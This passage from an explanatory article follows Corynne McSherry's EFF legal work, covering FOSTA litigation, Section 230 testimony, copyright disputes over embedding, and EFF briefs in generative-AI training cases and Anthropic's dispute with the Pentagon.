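Craigslist removed all its personal ads two days after Congress passed the bill, including those in non-sexual categories. It also closed the section where Eric Koszyk, a licensed massage therapist, had found many of his clients. Koszyk and four others sued in June 2018 to strike down the law. One was Alex Andrews, whose website let sex workers warn each other about violent clients. The others were Human Rights Watch, the Internet Archive and the Woodhull Freedom Foundation, which campaigns for the health and safety of sex workers and had begun censoring its own publications. McSherry was one of several lawyers on their appeal briefs. Robert Corn-Revere, the lead counsel, argued the final appeal.

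A judge first dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had not shown that FOSTA affected them. The D.C. Circuit revived it in 2020, partly because "facilitate" ordinarily means to make something easier, and Andrews's site arguably made sex work easier by sharing information about payment services. The district judge then upheld the law, and so did the appeals court in July 2023. Millett (2023) wrote for the court in *Woodhull Freedom Foundation v. United States of America* that a judge may strike down a law as too broad only if it prohibits a substantial amount of protected speech compared with what it may properly forbid.

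The court avoided that result by reading "promote or facilitate" narrowly, in the criminal-law sense of aiding and abetting, which requires intent to bring about the crime. The First Amendment does not protect speech that helps to commit a crime, so on this reading FOSTA prohibited little protected speech. EFF noted that the court had expressly excluded general advocacy about prostitution, general safety advice to sex workers and the preservation of old web pages. Those exclusions covered much of what the Woodhull Foundation, Andrews and the Internet Archive had feared prosecution for.

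Woodhull Freedom Foundation's *DC Circuit Upholds FOSTA* (2023), the lead plaintiff's statement, acknowledged that the foundation had not won the ruling it wanted but welcomed the court's narrow reading of the law. That reading did help, because a prosecutor in Washington can no longer treat a discussion of sex work as a crime. The decision did much less for Koszyk, because Craigslist had closed its sections voluntarily and had no duty to reopen them. EFF also thought it unclear whether someone could safely give a particular sex worker a list of trustworthy clients. Goldman (2023), in *DC Circuit Upholds FOSTA's Constitutionality by Narrowing It*, a law professor's commentary, added that FOSTA could still be a bad law even if it was constitutional.

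### Testimony on Section 230

On 16 October 2019, while the first Woodhull appeal was pending, McSherry defended Section 230 before two House subcommittees, which also heard witnesses from Google and Reddit. She argued that the law protects ordinary users at least as much as large companies, because few sites would publish strangers' words if each post could bring a lawsuit, and those that did would remove lawful posts to be safe. Weakening the law would also favor Google over small competitors, which could not afford the necessary lawyers and filtering software. Craigslist's response to FOSTA supported her prediction that sites would remove too much.

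Danielle Citron, a law professor at Boston University, made the most developed case for changing Section 230. The law protects sites that solicit intimate photographs posted without the subject's consent as fully as it protects sites that try to prevent abuse. Citron proposed that a site should keep its immunity only if it took reasonable steps against illegal uses of its service. Gretchen Peters of the Alliance to Counter Crime Online, which tracks drug and wildlife trafficking on social media, wanted Congress to withdraw immunity for hosting content related to terrorism and serious crime.

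Citron's proposal would have left careful sites protected, so McSherry's general warning about lawsuits does not fully answer it. Still, a court would have to decide what was reasonable, and a small site might run out of money before it could prove that it had behaved well. Keeping the law as it was, however, left some people with no remedy except to sue an anonymous user they might never identify. Congress adopted neither proposal that term.

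### Games, links and embedded pages

McSherry kept writing about copyright as legal director. In a January 2026 post on *corynne.mcsherry's Techdirt Profile* (2026), she criticised Daybreak, the owner of the online game EverQuest, for suing the makers of a modified version called The Hero's Journey. Daybreak said the project had copied its images and characters and cost it money. McSherry argued that the images came from software players had lawfully downloaded from the game's official source, and that the judge had cut short the copyright analysis. Daybreak then sent the judge's order to other fans who ran their own versions, and dozens of servers shut down even though the order did not bind them.

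Her next major copyright brief concerned links. Emmerich Newspapers publishes local papers in Mississippi, Arkansas and Louisiana. In 2023 it sued Particle Media, which runs the news app NewsBreak. When a reader tapped an Emmerich headline, NewsBreak opened a frame inside the app and the reader's phone fetched the article from Emmerich's server. Emmerich complained that readers would not realise they were still in NewsBreak, which showed its own advertisements. Particle said Emmerich's advertisements appeared too.

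Copyright owners have the exclusive right to display their work publicly. Under the "server test", which the Ninth Circuit adopted in 2007, only a party that stores a copy of a work and sends it to the viewer displays it. Someone who embeds a picture or page does not display it, because they only tell the viewer's browser where to find it. A Mississippi court applied this test and ruled for Particle on the framed articles. Emmerich appealed to the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

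In *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*, Stoltz, McSherry and Noble (2026) urged the court to keep the server test. They wrote on behalf of EFF, library associations, public interest groups and two technology trade associations, with Mitchell Stoltz as counsel of record, and pointed out that 90 per cent of web pages include material hosted by someone else. In a post about the brief, McSherry argued that a person who links to a picture cannot control it, because whoever runs the server can replace it at any time. The News/Media Alliance, which represents news publishers, had already supported Emmerich in a December 2025 brief, arguing that NewsBreak was showing entire pages surrounded by its own advertisements, without commentary. It asked the court not to extend the server test to "creative engineering" of that kind.

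On 27 August 2026, the Fifth Circuit ruled for Particle on framing, but for a different reason. Higginson (2026), in *Emmerich Newspapers, Incorporated v. Particle Media, Incorporated*, found the server test "on weak statutory footing" because the Copyright Act does not require an infringer to possess a copy. But the Act defines a public display as one that somebody transmits, and Emmerich's server did the transmitting. Higginson compared Particle to a switchboard operator, who cannot connect a call unless the other person picks up.

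In *5th Circuit puts its own spin on the server test*, Tushnet (2026) thought the two appeals courts now had the same rule in practice. Tushnet had filed a brief on Particle's side, but the comparison holds for a case like Emmerich's. The new test is less predictable in other cases, because it also depends on whether the source had permission to send the work. The court did not decide what would happen if an owner had no technical means of refusing a request.

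Emmerich's other claim arose from a fault that, between 2019 and 2021, caused NewsBreak to show some Android users full copies of Emmerich articles under NewsBreak's own web addresses. The district court had already held Particle liable for those copies. Emmerich argued that replacing its addresses also violated section 1202 of the DMCA, which forbids removing information that identifies a work or its owner and carries damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. Stoltz and colleagues warned that this theory would encourage a new wave of copyright trolls, citing the AF Holdings decision that McSherry had helped win in 2014. McSherry's post added that the theory could make an ordinary link shortener illegal.

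The court quoted the brief's argument that few people would look to a web address for a work's title or owner. But it refused to adopt the district court's holding that an address can never count as protected information. It sent the case back to Mississippi without deciding whether shortening or replacing an address that does count would break the law.

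## Generative AI enters the work, 2023 to 2026

In October 2023 several music publishers sued Anthropic for training its AI model, Claude, on song lyrics without permission. One of them was Universal, McSherry's opponent in the Lenz case. In March 2024 a group of authors sued the AI developer MosaicML and its owner, Databricks, over pirated books. In 2026 McSherry signed an EFF brief supporting the developers in each case.

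She had signed at least one brief about generative AI before then. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Public Knowledge* (2025) names her and her colleague Victoria (Tori) Noble as counsel. It concerned a lawsuit that programmers had brought against GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over a coding assistant trained on their code. The appeal was about section 1202 of the DMCA, the rule on identifying information that came up again in the Emmerich case.

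EFF set out its general position in a review of its work in 2025. It considers training AI models a fair use, because courts have long allowed people to copy works to analyse, index or search them. It accepts that creators have legitimate worries about AI but thinks expanding copyright will not protect their jobs from automation.

### Song lyrics and market dilution

In March 2026 the music publishers asked Judge Eumi Lee for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) reported that the publishers wanted her to hold that Anthropic had infringed the lyrics to 499 songs, both in training Claude on them and in Claude's output. Anthropic filed its own motion in April, arguing that the training was fair use and that users were responsible for any lyrics Claude produced, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic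 asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026).

A week later McSherry, Noble and Mitchell Stoltz filed the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) in support of Anthropic's motion. The brief opens with Sony's home video recorders, which went on sale in 1975. Film studios compared the machine to the Boston Strangler, but the Supreme Court ruled for Sony, and the film industry went on to earn money from video rentals. The three lawyers wanted Lee to see Claude as another general-purpose tool. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic copied lyrics to build Claude, while Sony did not copy any films to build its recorder.

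The publishers had argued that copyright exists to encourage human creation. EFF answered that courts had approved copying for image search, book search and plagiarism detection, none of which produces new art. It also argued that people who make things with AI are authors, as photographers are, and noted that the Copyright Office had registered more than 6,000 such works. The Office registers only the human contribution to a work, so the registrations show that people create with AI, but not that they authored everything it generates.

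Much of the brief concerns market dilution, the theory that training harms copyright owners because the model's non-infringing output competes with their works. Streaming services such as Spotify divide royalties among rightsholders in proportion to plays. If the publishers' songs account for 10 of every 100 plays and AI-assisted songs then attract another 25, the publishers' share falls from 10 per cent to 8 per cent, even if none of those songs copies their lyrics.

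EFF argued that this loss does not count because the use in dispute was Anthropic's copying of lyrics to build a text generator, not what other people later did with Claude. It also argued that the loss has to come from expression that copyright protects. In a case about Google's book search, an appeals court accepted that a reader might find a fact in a short extract and then not buy the book, but it disregarded that lost sale because copyright does not protect facts. Copyright does not protect musical styles either. EFF added that if new technology called for a new rule, Congress should write it.

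Two federal judges in San Francisco disagreed about dilution in June 2025. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup rejected the theory and compared the authors' complaint to an objection to teaching schoolchildren to write well. Two days later, in Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria replied that teaching children does not let one person produce countless competing books with very little effort. The law firm Fenwick called his opinion a roadmap for other authors in its comparison of the rulings, *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs*. Chhabria nevertheless ruled for Meta because the thirteen authors had no evidence of market harm, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026). Law360 reported in *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* that the authors later asked him for permission to appeal.

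EFF's distinction between training a model and what users do with it is not very convincing. Under Section 107, courts consider the effect of the use on the market, and competing songs are a foreseeable effect of building a machine that can write songs. EFF's argument about protected expression is better. Courts already ignore some real losses, such as the sales a song loses because a parody makes it look ridiculous. Chhabria's point about scale is a good reason to worry about songwriters' incomes, but it doesn't explain why competition that is lawful in small amounts should count as a copyright harm in large amounts.

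### Licences for training data

The publishers also claimed a more direct loss. They argued that because some AI companies pay for training data, a developer that trains without paying deprives rightsholders of a fee. EFF called this argument circular, like the record company's claim to a fee for the birthday video. If courts always counted the missing fee, the fourth fair use factor would favour the owner every time. Alsup and Chhabria had both refused to count it, so EFF could cite Chhabria on licences even though it opposed him on dilution.

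Before EFF filed its brief, the music companies' lawyers at Pryor Cashman had told Lee that the market was real, describing established arrangements for licensing music in bulk to large technology companies. Book publishers and the Authors Guild had also told her that unauthorised training interferes with deals that rightsholders are already signing, according to Publishers Weekly's *Publishers, Media Groups Back Concord Music Group's Suit Against Anthropic* (2026).

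Lost licence fees are less hypothetical when some buyers already pay them. In 1994 a federal appeals court counted lost photocopying fees against the oil company Texaco, partly because publishers had a working system for collecting them. But EFF suspected that some AI companies were paying for licences to avoid lawsuits, and such payments do not show that the law requires a licence.

A judge had already ruled against the start-up Ross Intelligence in 2025. Ross had trained a legal search engine with the help of Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the judge ruled against Ross partly because its copying threatened Westlaw's opportunities to license training data. An appeals court upheld the result on 29 September 2026. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called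 the case "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and stressed that Ross had wanted to compete directly with Westlaw.

EFF had also filed a brief in the Ross appeal, and the ruling was a setback for its view of fair use. It is less clear how much the ruling affects Claude, because Ross's system returned passages from court opinions and generated nothing new. The Copyright Alliance published Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), while Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticised the court for doing fair use a disservice. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that copyright lawyers expected litigants to test the ruling's reach almost immediately.

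EFF's other objection to licensing was that only the richest companies could afford it. Common Crawl, a small non-profit, has collected more than 9.5 petabytes of data from the web. The brief cites a study by Stefan Baack of Mozilla, who found that developers had used Common Crawl data to build at least 64 per cent of the large language models published between 2019 and 2023. Getting permission to use all of that data would mean finding the owners of countless web pages, many more than a decade old. A start-up could not do that, and EFF doubted that anyone could.

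Anthropic is an awkward example of this problem because it is one of the companies that could pay for licences. The Conference Board's *Judge Preliminarily Approves Settlement in Anthropic Copyright Case* (2025) put Anthropic's value at $183 billion. EFF's argument still applies to smaller developers, because the same fair use rule would bind them. But the lawsuit was about lyrics, and the music companies' bulk licences suggest that lyrics are easier to license for training than the whole web.

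Lee seemed open to Anthropic's defence at a daylong hearing on 21 October 2026. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reported that she suggested "mash-up" lyrics produced by AI might be fair use. She was less patient at a second hearing on 30 October, calling Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complaining that she could not get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer': Fair Use Fight Irks Anthropic Judge*.

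The case tracker *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic I*, from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, lists the judge's opinion as still to come, and it is unclear whether she accepted EFF's brief. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reported that on 4 November a judge dismissed claims over more than 20,000 songs but let the publishers try again. Those claims appear to belong to the publishers' second suit against Anthropic, which raises separate legal questions.

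### Pirated books and data provenance

MosaicML has admitted downloading Books3, a collection that included pirated books. The authors suing the company argued for what EFF called a data provenance rule, under which training cannot be fair use unless the developer lawfully acquired every copy in its training data. McSherry and Noble opposed the rule on 27 August 2026 in EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026). Many partners of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, develop or sell generative AI, so the group had a more direct commercial interest in the result than EFF did.

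The authors relied on Alsup's doubt in Bartz that copying from pirate sites could ever be fair use. McSherry and Noble pointed out that Alsup had expressly declined to decide the case on that basis. Edward Lee (2025), a law professor, had made a similar point to a Senate committee, saying that Alsup's remarks on piracy and Chhabria's on dilution were not necessary to their decisions. He also disagreed with both sets of remarks.

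But Alsup did conclude that Anthropic "had no entitlement to use pirated copies for its central library", as quoted in BakerHostetler's *Bartz v. Anthropic*. The library was a permanent collection that Anthropic kept for general purposes. Anthropic then agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. McSherry and Noble did not mention the library ruling in their brief. The ruling shows that a developer can pay heavily for how it acquired its books, but it does not establish the authors' rule, because Alsup approved the training itself.

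Chhabria looked at the downloading and the training together. He reasoned that calling the downloads piracy assumed the answer, since fair use analysis is meant to determine whether the copying was unlawful. McSherry and Noble agreed. They argued that a provenance rule would bring back the question of whether the copier acted in good faith, which the Supreme Court has treated sceptically since 1994 but has never completely ruled out. They borrowed an example from a leading copyright treatise, in which an undercover reporter lies to get a politician's private papers, to argue that the public should not lose what the reporter learned because of the lie.

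However, the reporter had no honest way to get the papers, whereas a developer can buy a novel in a shop. This difference also weakens the brief's argument about cost. McSherry and Noble warned that a developer would have to negotiate licences for everything in Common Crawl and leave out orphan works, whose owners nobody can find. But buying a copy is different from licensing the right to train on it, and Alsup had accepted training on books that Anthropic bought and scanned.

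Their argument about the word "every" was stronger. Large web collections inevitably contain some infringing copies that other people posted, and a developer can't check them all. A strict rule would penalise a researcher who used Common Crawl as well as a company that knowingly downloaded a pirate library.

Rightsholders had a narrower rule available. In October 2026, in a separate case against OpenAI, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argued that knowingly using pirated material should weigh heavily against fair use, though this would not rule it out. Even the law professor Matthew Sag, whom McSherry and Noble had cited on the impossibility of licensing the web, allowed for something similar. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), he supported OpenAI and rejected the dilution theory, but accepted that lawful access could matter to market harm in some circumstances.

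### Competing with *Bridgerton*

The Mosaic authors also argued that AI-assisted fiction could replace their own. McSherry and Noble answered with a hypothetical about Julia Quinn, who writes the *Bridgerton* romance novels. In it, a developer trains a model on millions of books, including one of Quinn's. Someone then uses the model to write new romances, and some of Quinn's readers buy those instead of hers.

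Quinn has lost sales, but she can sue over a new romance only if it is substantially similar to the protected parts of her own. A shared duke, ballroom and marriage of convenience are not enough, because copyright does not protect a genre. If the new books are not substantially similar, she cannot block their sale or demand a share of the proceeds. McSherry and Noble thought it made no sense to count the same lost sales against the developer.

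The two claims differ, though, because the developer copied Quinn's novel, and a human rival who only read it would not have. Under the dilution theory, Quinn would still have no rights over the new romances. Her lost sales would matter only in deciding whether the developer needed permission to copy her book. The example therefore shows that competition does not make the new books unlawful, but it does not settle whether courts should consider that competition when they judge the copying.

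The example had already appeared in Techdirt's *The U.S. Copyright Office's Draft Report On AI Training Errs*. In its 2025 draft, the Office proposed that courts consider how a model's generally similar output affects the market. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, in the Houston Law Review, criticised the Office for endorsing an untested theory. In the Ross appeal, a group including the AI Coalition for Data Integrity and a Hollywood writers' union called this dilution a recognised harm. No appeals court had adopted the theory when EFF filed its two briefs.

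McSherry and Noble also quoted the novelist Naomi Novik, who told Congress in 2014 that she had learned to write by producing fan fiction. She later published fantasy novels that probably competed with the books she had learned from. McSherry and Noble argued that, under the authors' theory, this later competition would have counted against her fan fiction. It is a good example of how far the theory could reach, although Novik could not produce novels as quickly as generative AI can.

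They cited Cox v. Sony to separate the developer's liability from its users'. The Supreme Court held in 2026 that a company does not infringe copyright merely by offering the public a service knowing that some people will use it to infringe. Cox, an internet provider, had carried its customers' traffic. The ruling helps an AI company when users generate infringing text, but it is less useful for defending the company's own copying of books.

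The rest of the Mosaic brief lists public benefits. California news organisations used OpenAI's models to build a searchable database of about 1.5 million pages of police records, and another tool describes images to blind people. These uses are valuable, but developers might still have been able to pay for some of the books used to train the models. In *EFF to Courts*, a post about the two briefs, Noble and McSherry (2026) warned against using copyright to protect existing gatekeepers and the profits of large rightsholders.

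Judge Charles Breyer had planned to hear the Mosaic motions on 30 October 2026. PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026) reported that the court moved the hearing to 18 December, by video. Breyer had required outside groups to ask permission before filing briefs, and he is due to consider nine such requests that day, including EFF's. Publishers have asked to file a brief supporting the authors.

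### Anthropic and the Pentagon

EFF also supported Anthropic in a dispute unrelated to copyright. In early 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth demanded a version of Claude that the military could use for any lawful purpose. If Anthropic refused, the government would either compel it to build one or declare it a supply chain risk, according to The Argument's *Anthropic is somehow both too dangerous to allow and essential*. Hegseth announced the designation on 27 February. The Next Web's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the Pentagon* (2026) noted that the government had previously applied the label to Huawei and ZTE, Chinese firms it accused of building surveillance backdoors into their equipment.

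McSherry and a colleague discussed the case in June in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026). They wrote that Anthropic had refused to let the government use its models to kill people autonomously or spy on Americans. The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for what it says in public, and they argued that the designation punished Anthropic for its public refusal and had little to do with national security.

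The Pentagon's demand suggests it believes the law, rather than a supplier's conditions, should decide what the military does with a model. The government can normally stop buying from a company whose terms it dislikes. But the designation also required other government contractors to cut Anthropic out of their work. That makes the claim of retaliation more plausible, since the Pentagon could have protected its own operations by choosing another supplier.

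Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. Such an injunction blocks the sanctions while the case continues but does not finally decide who is right. EFF and its allies filed another brief on 18 June supporting Anthropic's request for summary judgment.

By then the government had also imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic had shut the models down to comply. The government said it feared people could use the models to find and exploit software flaws. The shutdown was temporary, and a newer Fable model was publicly available by November.

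Noble and McSherry objected that other companies' models had similar abilities but faced only a voluntary scheme, in which developers submit models for government testing 30 days before release. They also argued that the controls kept the best models from people trying to fix software before attackers could exploit it. In the 1990s, EFF had challenged export controls on encryption software and helped establish that the First Amendment protects code as speech. They thought restrictions on AI models raised the same concerns.

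Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who generally favour light regulation, criticised the controls on similar grounds in the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation*. They predicted that unexplained restrictions would make companies slower to release new models.

Noble and McSherry doubted claims that Mythos was exceptionally dangerous. They accused Anthropic of adding to public anxiety and wrote that regulators "should be cutting through the hype, not feeding it". Their evidence was that competitors were catching up. That is a good argument against restricting one company, but it doesn't show that the ability to break into computers is harmless, and several models with that ability may be more dangerous than one.

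They criticised the administration for cutting back rules meant to address AI-enabled cyberattacks on government systems. They accepted that the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI might eventually justify limited regulation, provided the rules responded to real risks, applied evenly to all companies and were no more burdensome than necessary. The article does not propose a particular test or safety standard, or discuss whether people could lose control of advanced AI.
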